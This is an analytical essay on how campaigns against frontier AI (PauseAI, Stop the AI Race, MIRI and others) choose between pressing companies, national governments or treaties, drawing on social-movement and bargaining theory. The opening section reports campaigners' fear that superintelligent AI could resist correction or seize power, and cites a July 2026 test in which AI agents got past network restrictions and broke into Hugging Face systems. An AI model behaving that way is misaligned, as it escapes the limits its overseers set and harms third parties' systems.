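# How AI risk campaigns choose between national governments, international bodies and companies

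## Who can be asked to act on AI risk

In March 2026 a San Francisco protest group, Stop the AI Race, asked the heads of three AI companies to promise to stop building more powerful models if every competitor did the same. In November it asked Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty.

Public campaigns on AI risk try to slow, regulate or ban the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Protest groups and research institutes run most of these campaigns, and some AI company employees have recently joined in. Only a few companies build frontier models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI (Grok), and China also has developers. Most of the campaigns began in 2023 or later, and together they have pressed company chiefs, a city government, national politicians and the United Nations.

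### What the campaigns fear

Campaigners' central fear is loss of control. The leading companies are trying to build what campaigners call superintelligence, which La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, an AFP report on the November protests, describes as AI that can surpass human cognitive abilities. Campaigners argue that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably do what people want. A system with its own aims might resist correction or take power, and in the worst case humanity would not survive. PauseAI (2026) quoted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, as saying that most experts put the chance of extinction at 10 to 50 percent if companies succeed in building superintelligence. The figure is Russell's summary of expert opinion, because the risk itself can't be measured, and many researchers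 would put it much lower.

Some of the worry is about more immediate harms than extinction. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test got past network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* named that incident among the events that preceded a London march in November. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) reported that marchers in San Francisco also brought up job cuts, rents and environmental harm. This mix of concerns affects whom campaigns target, because a city or a parliament can do something about rents and layoffs, while the extinction argument leads almost directly to a demand for a worldwide rule.

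*March to Stop Superintelligence*, a web page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from the premise that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth dies. If that is true, a ban in one country protects nobody for long, not even its own people, because developers elsewhere will continue until one succeeds.

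### Why stopping alone looks futile

Few of these groups think it is enough for one company to stop, and they cite the race between developers as the reason. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* attributes the race to incentives, since the company with the best model can charge far more for it and the country with the best AI industry gains economic and strategic power. People inside the labs may understand the danger and still have strong reasons to work on capabilities. Zack Davis, a former software engineer who joined the November protest, said in Enikos' *Stop The AI Race* that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does.

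Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma. If there are two labs, each wins the market by racing when its rival slows down, and loses it by slowing down when its rival races. So each lab races whatever the other does, and both end up with a danger they would have preferred to avoid.

Calling the race between AI labs a prisoner's dilemma assumes that each lab would rather keep racing even if the others stopped, which may be wrong. In the announcement of its March protest, Stop The AI Race (2026) recalled that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an audience at Davos that he would agree to a pause with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind "right now" if coordination were possible. If he meant it, his first choice is for both labs to slow down, and he races only because he expects the other to.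 Game theorists call this an assurance game. It is much easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because each side needs a believable promise from the other and some way to check it. The group's demand for a conditional pause fits that case. Each chief executive would promise to halt work on more powerful models if all rival labs halted too, and outside auditors would check that everyone complied.

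In a real prisoner's dilemma the same promise would achieve little unless someone could punish the labs that broke it, because each lab would gain by breaking it. Much of the disagreement about whom to press is about which of these two games the companies are playing. Clémence Peyrot, who runs the French group Pause IA, told AFP that only a treaty between states can stop the race and that companies cannot be trusted to keep people safe. The labs' employees seem to be closer to her view than to the March demand. In July 2026 more than a thousand of them signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the reasoning is that a lab that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs want a neutral body that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules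 at the same time.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected critics' early objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves, a point the letter partly concedes. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought the appeal was in bad faith: "It is their company. They could just stop."

Sinofsky's objection should be taken seriously. If the danger is as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, a single company's exit only postpones human extinction. But if the danger grows with the number of leading labs and the speed at which they push each other, a leading lab that stopped would reduce it somewhat even if nobody followed. It might also slow the others, since followers often copy the leader. That view gives campaigns a reason to press one company, but most of them do not hold it, or at least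 do not put it first.

### Addressee and remedy

A campaign's addressee is the person or institution it publicly asks to act. Its remedy is the decision it wants, classified by whether that decision would cover one company, one country, two countries or the world. People often confuse the two, as when they call a march outside OpenAI a "company campaign" although the marchers want a pause that covers China.

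Stop the AI Race has directed its demands at different levels of government. Its founder, Trazzi, called a march in September 2026 to ask San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause inside the city. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) dates a rally by the group to 17 September. The following month, protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and regulation from Congress, as KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported. PauseAI describes a December 2025 protest in Amsterdam that urged the Dutch government and ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, to cut off companies that are developing superintelligence. It also lists a UN demonstration for immediate global regulation of frontier models.

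| Addressee | Remedy: one company | Remedy: one city or country | Remedy: two countries or the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | ASML to stop supplying developers of superintelligence (December 2025) | none | Chiefs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to promise a conditional pause (March 2026) |
| Local or national government | Dutch government to stop ASML's supplies to the same developers (December 2025) | Congress to regulate AI (October 2026); San Francisco to enforce a pause in the city (September 2026) | Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty that bans superintelligence (November 2026) |
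| International body | none | none | United Nations demonstration for global regulation of frontier models |

Most of the empty cells are combinations that make little sense. For example, a company cannot write a country's law, and the UN cannot give orders to an AI firm. One exception is that campaigners could ask an international body to press a government to change its own rules. Human rights campaigners have long done this, but no prominent AI campaign seems to have tried it.

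Reach is also different from effect. ASML's decision would be one company's decision, yet PauseAI expects it to halt the whole industry, because virtually all the chips for training frontier models depend on ASML's machines. (That looks too strong as stated. Labs would still have the chips they already own.)

The cell with the most examples is the one where campaigners ask a national government for an international rule. The July letter belongs there because it is addressed to Washington and calls for a framework that several countries would share. So does the march page for Yudkowsky and Soares' book, which calls on national leaders to declare support for a treaty and begin drafting it. In the speech *A future worth fighting for*, De Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, told American political leaders to "negotiate a treaty". PauseAI volunteers write to their own members of parliament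 with much the same request.

No world legislature exists for campaigns to petition, and only states can sign treaties. PauseAI points out that a small group of countries often starts a treaty and others join later, so a campaign for a global rule first needs the support of a few governments.

The combination can also fail when a president has ample power over his own country's companies but doesn't want to share rules with other countries. He is then a good person to ask for a national law but a poor one to ask for a treaty. A strict federal statute would give the October protesters most of what they asked for, but people who think that one country's ban protects nobody would see it as a first step at best.

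### The main groups

Most of the groups have a usual addressee, though few stick to it.

- PauseAI: Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and PauseAI's *About Us* records that its first action was a protest at Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels; it now mainly asks national politicians to start treaty talks.
- PauseAI US: Holly Elmore founded this separate organisation, which PauseAI lists as a California nonprofit with a registration date of 24 January 2024; it addresses American politicians, and Elmore has described its aim as a global moratorium.
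- Stop the AI Race: Michael Trazzi's group has marched since March 2026, at first to company chiefs.
- StopAI: Sam Kirchner, Guido Reichstadter and others started it in 2024, and it confronts companies directly, as in the July 2025 protest at OpenAI's office that Stop AI (2025) announced.
- ControlAI: Andrea Miotti's organisation dates from 2023 and lobbies legislators, above all in Britain.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI): Yudkowsky co-founded this research centre in 2000 and Soares is its president; it addresses governments, and in May 2026 it published a draft international agreement on the model of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
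- The Future of Life Institute: founded in 2014, it works through open letters, among them a March 2023 call for a six-month halt to AI training and an October 2025 petition for a ban on superintelligence research, both of which Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) describes.
- Stop Killer Robots: this coalition of non-governmental organisations formed in 2012 and asks states, mostly at the UN, for a treaty on autonomous weapons; frontier models are not its subject.

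Campaigners' choice of whom to pressure can depend as much on temperament as on analysis. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* noted that climate hunger strikers had targeted governments, whereas the AI hunger strikers of 2025 sat outside the labs. Trazzi, one of the AI strikers, said that a company feels pressure when people come every day and are "actually being annoying".

### Who can bind an AI developer now

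A government can bind the companies that operate on its territory, which for most frontier developers means the United States. At the federal level, Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which included transparency requirements. Some states have gone further by passing laws. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York has enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act. Neither law forbids anyone to train a more powerful model. Trazzi asked San Francisco to do so, but it is far from clear whether a city could.

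The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers companies that sell AI in the EU wherever they are based, and it includes testing and transparency duties for developers of the most capable models. In late 2025, Transformer expected the EU to weaken and delay the Act. The EU has since passed a law that delays the duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, with new dates of December 2027 and August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

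No treaty limits frontier AI worldwide. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit what companies may build. The UN's scientific panel on AI has warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with the technology. It can advise governments but has no power over developers.

The agreement Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 also falls well short of a treaty. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation while Xi asked for coordination on safety. Trump then told reporters that the two had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that both sides want a human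 involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Both are American accounts of a conversation, and neither describes a limit on training models.

The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trump will go into that meeting after Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted. A formal treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate.

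## What decides where a campaign directs its demands

The US Senate's two-thirds rule makes a treaty harder to win than an ordinary law, however good the arguments for it. Political scientists call such features of a political system its political opportunity structure, which also includes the number of places where outsiders can get a hearing and whether they have allies in office. Other theorists have studied how groups move a dispute from one institution to another, how they enlist support abroad, and why a president who wants a deal may still fail to deliver it. These theories are mostly compatible, but they differ on how much calculation goes into a campaign's choice of target.

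### Openings in the political system

Peter Eisinger brought the idea of political opportunity into the study of protest in 1973 with an article on 43 American cities. He reasoned that protest is risky and unlikely to work where officials ignore or punish outsiders, and that people have easier ways to get what they want where officials listen readily. He therefore expected protest to be most common in cities that were only partly open to outsiders, and this is roughly what he found.

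Herbert Kitschelt applied the idea to whole countries in 1986, when he compared the movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He looked at how open each state was to new demands and how able it was to carry out its decisions. Sweden was open and effective, so opponents worked through the political parties and shifted national energy policy. The French state was effective but closed, so opponents turned to confrontation, and the state built its reactors anyway. The American system gave opponents many points of access but had trouble carrying out any national plan, so they used licensing hearings and lawsuits to delay plants one at a time. The four movements opposed the same technology but put pressure on different people and used different tactics.

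American AI policy looks a little like Kitschelt's American case. California and New York have acted while the federal government has pulled back, so campaigners can find receptive officials more easily than they can win a decision that binds everyone.

The idea fails when people misread their chances, since an opening that nobody notices changes nothing. It is also easy to abuse, because after any victory an observer can find some feature of the system that "allowed" it, and a theory used that way can't predict which campaigns will succeed. In the introduction to *Players and Arenas*, which he edited with Duyvendak, the sociologist James Jasper objected that other people with different goals limit protesters more than structures do. Congress, for example, can be a good or a bad target depending on who sits in it, and the November 2026 elections changed its members without changing its rules.

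### Moving the issue to a friendlier venue

A venue is an institution with the authority to decide an issue, such as a legislature, a court or a regulator. Venue shopping means taking an issue to the venue most likely to decide it favourably. The classic account comes from the American political scientists Baumgartner and Jones. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991) outlined their 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, which studied eight issues, including nuclear power, pesticides and smoking.

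Their account starts with an industry on comfortable terms with the officials who oversee it. Public enthusiasm protects this arrangement. In 1955, Americans expected atomic power to be "too cheap to meter", and few outsiders saw any reason to interfere. Critics then associate the technology with something else, such as radiation or cancer. This gives other institutions a reason to claim some authority over the issue, and their hearings and rulings bring more bad news, which draws in more institutions. Policy can stay much the same for decades and then change within a few years.

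For years the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the American nuclear power industry, and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw it. Critics gained access to licensing hearings, courts and rival committees. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and dissolved the joint committee soon afterwards. In *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (1991), Baumgartner and Jones called this kind of event "subsystem collapse", in which interests unfriendly to the industry break into the place where policy gets made.

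Different levels of government also tend to favor different policies. Baumgartner and Jones found that American states and localities are generally more receptive to policies that attract investment, while the federal government is more likely to pursue policies that support consumption. A city that competes for employers is therefore unlikely to agree to shut down its most glamorous industry, which is close to what Michael Trazzi's group asked San Francisco to do in September 2026.

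The dispute over logging in British Columbia is an example of how groups choose venues. In 1993 the provincial government opened much of Clayoquot Sound, on the west coast of Vancouver Island, to logging, and police arrested more than 800 people who blockaded a road there. Environmental groups then took the dispute abroad, appealing to the public and to companies that bought Canadian wood and paper. The textbook explanation is that they had lost at home and expected to do better elsewhere.

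Pralle (2003) accepted the basic theory in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, a study of how Canadian forest campaigns became international, but found that groups experiment more and calculate less than the phrase "venue shopping" suggests. They also pick venues that suit their own needs and identity, so a group that is good at lawsuits tends to choose the courts. When activists come to understand a problem differently, a different venue seems the natural place to address it, even if their odds there are no better. By this reasoning, anyone who accepts that superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone will see a national regulator as the wrong venue, however willing it is to act.

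Venue shopping can also backfire, as Pralle (2006) argued in *The “Mouse That Roared”*, a study of the Canadian campaign against lawn and garden pesticides. Hudson, a small town in Quebec, restricted their use in 1991. Two lawn-care companies sued, hoping the courts would be friendlier to them, but lost in the Supreme Court of Canada in 2001. The ruling set a national precedent, and other towns then copied Hudson with much more confidence.

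In the United States, the Supreme Court also allowed local pesticide rules, in 1991, but the industry then persuaded most state legislatures to take that power away from towns. In *Timing and Sequence in Agenda Setting and Policy Change*, Pralle attributes the difference between the countries to timing: who had already mobilised when the conflict began, and who managed to shift venues at the key moments. Opponents can undo a favourable decision by a lower-level venue if they persuade a higher one to overrule it.

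Local rules also suit pesticides better than they suit AI. A town that restricts lawn spraying gets the whole benefit of its rule, because the lawns stay where they are. If a town restricted AI training, a developer could move its training runs to another town, and people in the first town would be no safer from them.

### Going abroad to press the government at home

The Clayoquot campaigners enlisted foreigners against their own province. The best-known description of this tactic is in Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), which calls it the boomerang pattern. *From Transnational to Transcalar* sets out the sequence. A government blocks local activists who want to change a policy. The activists ask international organisations for help, and those organisations rally foreign governments or international institutions to press the actors who blocked the change.

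One of Keck and Sikkink's main cases is Argentina under the military junta that took power in 1976. The junta's forces kidnapped and killed thousands of people, and relatives got nothing from the courts. Argentine groups passed evidence to Amnesty International and to sympathetic foreign officials. The United States cut military aid, and the Organization of American States' Inter-American Commission on Human Rights sent a mission in 1979. Disappearances fell sharply. But by then the junta had destroyed most of the armed opposition, and other things had changed too, so one can't credit the whole fall to foreign pressure.

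The boomerang fails when foreigners have nothing the government needs, whereas Argentina wanted aid, loans and respectability. Keck and Sikkink also thought the method worked best when the issue was physical harm to vulnerable people, with a short and clear chain from the culprit to the injury. AI campaigns that target Washington do badly on both counts. Few governments can withhold anything the United States badly wants, and the harm campaigners fear most lies in the future and has no victims yet. A boomerang aimed at a smaller country, such as the Netherlands, where ASML is based, would have better prospects, although Dutch activists have less need of it because they aren't shut out of their own politics.

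Foreign involvement can still matter in countries where activists have access to policymakers. *Non-domestic Sources of Canadian Boreal Forest Policy* concluded that changes to the management of Canada's northern forests would probably have come later and been smaller without outside influence, especially that of the International Boreal Conservation Campaign. Much of that work involved direct participation in Canadian policymaking, and less than one might expect involved threats to buyers. A foreign group may therefore achieve more by lobbying the government than by organising a boycott.

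*Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes the reverse pattern, in which international organisations that meet an obstacle at the international level start a campaign through local groups, whose pressure then travels back up. In the usual boomerang, local people ask for help, which gives campaigners some claim to speak for them, whereas in the inverse kind campaigners have to find people to speak for. PauseAI's letter-writing to national politicians in pursuit of a treaty is somewhat similar, but the volunteers who write the letters hold the view themselves, which partly answers the worry about legitimacy.

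*The New Transnational Activism* (Sidney Tarrow, 2005) describes more generally how activists move claims between domestic and international levels. Sometimes they take a domestic claim to an international institution or a foreign government, as in the boomerang. Sometimes they fight an international dispute at home, as when farmers angry at a decision in Brussels block roads in their own country. A protest can also change scale when news of a local action reaches people elsewhere, either through existing ties or through a go-between who connects groups that did not know each other. They decide that they are in much the same position and copy the action, and at some point the groups start to coordinate.

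On 15 February 2003 millions of people in hundreds of cities marched against the coming invasion of Iraq. Organisers had coordinated the date across borders, but most marchers were still addressing their own governments, a point Tarrow emphasised. He thought that nearly all transnational activists remain rooted in national networks, which supply their money, contacts and sense of what is possible. Attempts to spread a campaign across borders fail when no go-between exists or when people abroad don't recognise the problem as theirs. Even a campaign that does spread can change little. The Iraq marches were among the largest in history, but the American and British governments went to war the following month.

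### Leaders who bargain at two tables

A campaign for a treaty needs a national leader with the power to sign one. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes such leaders as sitting at two tables, an international one with foreign leaders and a domestic one with legislators, government agencies, interest groups and their own political advisers. A move that makes sense at one table may hurt them politically at the other, and they cannot ignore either.

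Any deal a negotiator reaches abroad needs ratification at home. Putnam used "ratification" for any formal or informal process of domestic approval or cooperation that the deal requires, including a Senate vote or trade unions' willingness to live with an austerity programme. He defined a country's win-set as all the possible international agreements that would get enough support at home in a yes-or-no vote. The vote excludes amendments because changing the text means going back to the other side. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only where their win-sets overlap. Before the 1982 Falklands war, British and Argentine negotiators produced several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons.

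A small win-set, meaning that few possible deals would be approved at home, makes agreement less likely but gives a leader a bargaining advantage, since he can truthfully say that his people would never accept more. While negotiating the Panama Canal treaty, the US secretary of state told the Panamanians several times that the text had to satisfy at least 67 senators.

Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. The German chancellor Helmut Schmidt promised extra government spending and tax relief worth 1 percent of national output, the Japanese prime minister Takeo Fukuda promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices by the end of 1980. All three faced strong opposition at home, but their governments carried out almost all of the package. In each country, a faction already wanted what the foreign governments were asking for. It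 was too weak to win alone, but foreign pressure allowed it to win. Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus he seemed to concede. American officials who wanted a tougher energy policy even used the boomerang tactic from inside the government, inviting their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder.

Putnam thought that foreign pressure was necessary at the Bonn summit of 1978 but would not have been enough without allies inside each government. A campaign that wants a treaty therefore has to build a faction in at least two countries, which is more work than persuading two leaders. Xi Jinping also needs domestic support, even though China is not a democracy. Putnam showed that ratification need not be democratic, using the example of the special say that Japan's military had over the London Naval Treaty of 1930. None of the organisations that lead the Western campaigns is based in China,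 so they are working on domestic politics in only one of the two countries that matter.

Putnam also distinguished voluntary from involuntary defection. A leader may choose to break a promise he could keep, as in the prisoner's dilemma, or he may intend to keep it but fail to win approval at home. Outsiders often can't tell which has happened, and fear of either can stop an agreement from forming. This matters for the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race wants from company chiefs. Even if every chief executive sincerely prefers to stop once the others stop, each must get the promise past a board, investors and staff, and knows that the others must too.

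Putnam assumed that leaders negotiate because they want an agreement they can ratify, but historians have doubts about that. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses archival research on the Vietnam talks to challenge his theory. The episode is hard to fit into any simple model because Richard Nixon's presidential campaign, a domestic player, preferred that the talks fail and encouraged the South Vietnamese government to hold out until after the American election. Leaders also enter negotiations to look busy or to calm protesters, so a campaign that persuades them to hold talks may achieve nothing more.

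Who the leader is may matter as much as how many votes he needs. According to an old saying, only Nixon, with his anti-communist record, could go to China. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) examined whether hawks are better than doves at getting arms control agreements ratified, and accepted that the logic behind the saying reflects a real asymmetry between them. A president who scorns regulation could probably win over senators who would reject the same AI treaty from a keen regulator, but he is much less likely to want one.

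### Authorities other than the state

Elizabeth Armstrong and Mary Bernstein's *Culture, Power, and Institutions* (2008) argues that governments share authority over people's lives with many other institutions, among them churches, companies, universities, professions and the media. Each has its own rules about who counts and what is normal. In this account, a movement targets the institution that produces the harm it cares about. On this view, a protest at a medical conference is as political as a march on parliament, and isn't a second-best choice by people who failed to gain access to parliament.

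For decades American psychiatry classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, and employers and courts relied on that judgement. Gay activists disrupted meetings of the American Psychiatric Association and argued their case inside it, and in 1973 its board removed the diagnosis. The change did not need a vote in a legislature because the activists had targeted the body that controlled the diagnosis, whose decision influenced people far beyond its own members.

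Pressuring an institution fails when it can't bind the people whose behavior the campaign wants to change. Psychiatrists could drop a diagnosis for everyone because everyone deferred to their manual. But an AI company controls only its own conduct, and a professional body of computer scientists could condemn work on superintelligence without stopping anyone from hiring its members to do it. Pressuring companies directly rather than through government, which scholars call private politics, can still work well, depending on how the industry is structured.

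### A rough way to compare targets

Most of these theories concern one of three quantities, which a campaign could combine in a crude formula. The formula is illustrative, and the numbers below are invented.

Value of a target = chance of moving it × share of the risky activity its decision covers × chance the decision holds

"Chance of moving it" should mean the chance that the campaign's own effort brings about the decision, since a group gains nothing by demanding what was going to happen anyway. Opportunity structure, friendlier venues and foreign pressure affect this chance. Putnam's ratification problem affects both the chance of a decision and the chance that it lasts. Armstrong and Bernstein widen the list of institutions worth considering, which adds rows to the table.

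Suppose a campaign must choose between a company that does a fifth of the risky work, a national government whose firms do three fifths of it, and a treaty that would cover nearly all of it. The company is the easiest to influence but also the most likely to reverse its decision later.

| Target | Chance of moving it | Share covered | Chance it holds | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.012 |
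| National government | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.018 |
| Treaty | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| National government, after half the covered work moves abroad | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.009 |

The government has the highest value, 0.018, and the treaty has the lowest. If half of the work that the government controls moves to other countries, its value drops to 0.009 and the company overtakes it. The government and the company are level when the government covers 40 percent of the activity. To beat the government's original 0.018, the treaty would need about a 4 percent chance of success instead of 1 percent. Nobody can tell a 1 percent chance from a 4 percent chance in this field, so a campaigner who did this calculation honestly would often have no confident answer.

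The formula also assumes that covering half of the activity removes half of the danger. On Yudkowsky and Soares' premise, it removes almost none, and the treaty is the better choice even if its chance of success is very small. If partial coverage does reduce the danger, the table is roughly right. Much of the disagreement over whom to press depends on this assumption, and better estimates of political odds would not settle it.

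The formula leaves out several things, the largest being the effect of one win on another. If a company's promise to pause raised the chance of a national law from 5 to 15 percent, because legislators could no longer call the demand unrealistic, the value of pressing the company would rise by 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.36, or about 0.007. (The 0.36 is the share the government's law would cover times the law's chance of holding.) The company's total would then be 0.019, slightly above the government's in the first comparison. Such spillovers favour easy targets, because they depend on the campaign winning first. They can also be negative, since a voluntary promise may persuade legislators that the problem is already being dealt with.

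The formula also leaves out recruitment and publicity. It gives a value near zero to a march past a famous company's office that has no chance of changing what the company does, but the march may still bring in volunteers and reporters. A group with 200 members may reasonably care more about having 2,000 next year than about influencing any decision this year.

### Whom protesters have addressed

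In *The Targets of Social Movements*, Van Dyke, Soule and Taylor (2004) analysed 4,654 protest events in the United States between 1968 and 1975. Nearly every movement directed some protest at the state, but environmental, peace, international human rights, ethnic and single-policy movements were more likely to appeal to government, while the civil rights, women's and gay and lesbian movements were more likely to address public opinion and institutions outside the state.

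The split supports Armstrong and Bernstein up to a point. Where employers, schools, doctors or public opinion were doing much of the harm, protesters targeted them. Peace and environmental groups wanted things that mainly a government could provide, such as an end to a war or a law on pollution. AI risk groups resemble the peace and environmental groups, and their drift towards governments in 2026 fits the American pattern.

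The data cover only eight unusual years in one country, and a count of protest events leaves out letters, lawsuits and private meetings, where much of the pressure on officials happens. The data also record only whom protesters addressed, which may not be whom they most wanted to influence. In *Where's the Food Fight?*, Lelieveldt studied two Dutch campaigns on livestock farming, one against fast-growing "booster" broiler chickens and one against giant barns, and asked whether some targets serve as proxies for others. Protesters outside OpenAI, for example, may mainly be trying to reach Congress through television coverage.

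*Confronting the State, the Corporation, and the Academy* (Walker, Martin and McCarthy, 2008) compares protests against government, corporate and educational targets, using events the New York Times reported between 1960 and 1990. These institutions differ in their weak points and in how they respond to protesters, whom they can repress, make concessions to, or channel into routine procedures such as hearings. The paper found strong evidence that these differences affect how disruptive protest becomes. A campaign's choice of target therefore influences its tactics, but some people choose a tactic first and then a target that suits it. The AI hunger strikers of 2025 may have chosen companies this way, since a parliament deals with people at its gates every day and a company does not.

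A single newspaper is a poor sample of protest because editors prefer to cover large, violent or nearby events. A quiet picket at a company's branch office in Ohio had little chance of appearing, so the sample probably undercounts small protests against companies, by an amount that can't be determined from the paper alone.

Doug Imig and Sidney Tarrow did a comparable count for Europe in *Contentious Europeans* (2001), using Reuters reports of protest between 1984 and 1997. Although the European Union already decided a great deal of farm, fishing and trade policy, only about one protest in twenty concerned the EU or its policies. In more than four fifths of those, people protested within their own countries, usually against national targets. Reuters, like the New York Times, favoured large events, and the EU has gained powers since. But Lelieveldt also noted that most food campaigns still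 take place within national settings, although much policymaking has moved to the European and international levels.

Treaty campaigns may struggle to mobilise people around an international body. People protest where they live, at institutions they recognise, and the EU held real power for decades before there were even a modest number of protests about it. An AI treaty body doesn't exist yet. But if people will turn out mainly to protest at national targets, a campaign can ask national leaders for an international rule, as most AI treaty campaigns already do.

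### Strategy, habit and funding

Every theory above except Pralle's and Jasper's tends to assume that a group surveys its options and picks the best. The evidence for this is mixed. *Shopping or Specialization?* (Buffardi, Pekkanen and Smith, 2015) tested the idea on non-profit organisations that engage in policy, most of which did not describe themselves as advocacy groups. These organisations approached both the executive and legislative branches, and both elected officials and bureaucrats, but tended to stick to one level of government. The area an organisation served and the source of its revenue predicted where it went, but its age, capacity and structure did not.

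The finding about capacity is surprising, because a bigger and more able group would be expected to choose its targets more freely. The source of a group's money does seem to matter. An organisation that depends on city grants deals with the city, and one whose donors care about federal policy goes to Washington. However, most of these non-profits mainly provided services and did some political work alongside, so a campaign that exists only to change policy might move between targets more.

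*Shopping in the political arena* reports a survey of charter-school advocates in three American states, who are closer to dedicated campaigners. (Charter schools receive public money but operate outside much of the ordinary school system's control.) Advocates preferred lawmakers who shared their views, as a strategist would. Most were also drawn to any venue already working on the issue, and their resources limited how many venues they could cover. Choosing an active venue can be sensible, because a decision is easier to influence while it is under consideration. It also means that lawmakers partly determine where advocates go by taking up an issue.

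Jasper argues that groups often don't optimise, even when they try, because they are never completely unified. They have several goals that they can't easily rank, and factions compete to make their own goal the official one. A formula like the one above needs a single definition of value, but a real organisation may contain people who want a treaty, people who want a local job-protection law and people who mostly want company. Jasper adds that such groups almost always spend more time on their own internal business than on outsiders.

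Pralle's description of trial and error fits Stop the AI Race better than calculation does, although the group offers the strongest evidence of calculation among AI groups. It changed its addressee twice between March and November 2026, so it was clearly reconsidering its target. But it also changed the remedy it sought each time, and a group calculating the best route to one fixed goal would not be expected to change the goal as well. The group also stayed near home throughout, in a city where several of the companies and many of its supporters are based.

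Geography alone would have predicted the targets that ControlAI in Britain and PauseAI US chose. Those choices can still be sound, because a group knows its own country's politicians and its members can vote there. The best reading of the evidence is that location, funding and membership limit groups to a few possible targets, and that groups then choose among these with some care. British members of parliament normally answer letters only from constituents, so a theory of the best target in the world is of limited use to a volunteer in Leeds.

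## How the structure of an industry changes the target

A volunteer in Leeds has one member of parliament, but she could be a customer of any company that sells to the public. Companies can also change course without waiting for a vote. Michael Brune, who ran the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an American environmental group, said that "Companies were more responsive to public opinion than certain legislatures were." *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) quotes him to explain why activists began pressuring companies directly. It also cites the Sierra Club, which announced that it was going to "the customers" after it failed to get the Senate to raise fuel economy standards.

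Balsiger's *Corporations as Players and Arenas* describes a French campaign against sweatshops that followed a similar path. In the early 1990s many groups lobbied for a "social clause" in the world's main trade agreement, which would have obliged trading partners to respect minimum labour standards. Most states opposed it. Petitions aimed at clothing retailers, which had begun alongside the lobbying, then became the main strategy. The campaigners also targeted shops because they wanted consumers to think about how their clothes were made.

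### What a firm weighs

Baron and Diermeier model a campaign as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The activist demands a change, promises a reward if the firm makes it, and threatens harm if the firm refuses. The reward might be public praise, a seal of approval or a promise to leave the firm alone. The harm might be a boycott, bad press, disrupted operations or trouble hiring students. The firm accepts if

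profit after the change + reward ≥ current profit − harm

Suppose a clothing firm earns 100, and paying a living wage in its overseas factories would cut that to 92. An activist can offer praise worth 1 if the firm agrees and do damage worth 5 if it refuses. Agreeing leaves the firm with 93 and refusing leaves it with 95, so it refuses. If the activist instead asks for a smaller pay rise that costs the firm 6, agreeing also leaves it with 95, so it is just willing to agree, and the activist has no reason to ask for less. Whether it agrees to the smaller rise or refuses, the firm ends up 5 worse off than if nobody had noticed it, and Baron and Diermeier say that a campaign is similar to extortion.

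The activist doesn't know whether a firm will weigh the offer at all, since some firms refuse on principle. If p is the chance that the firm is responsive, then

gain from the campaign = p × (value of the change − cost of the reward) − (1 − p) × cost of inflicting the harm

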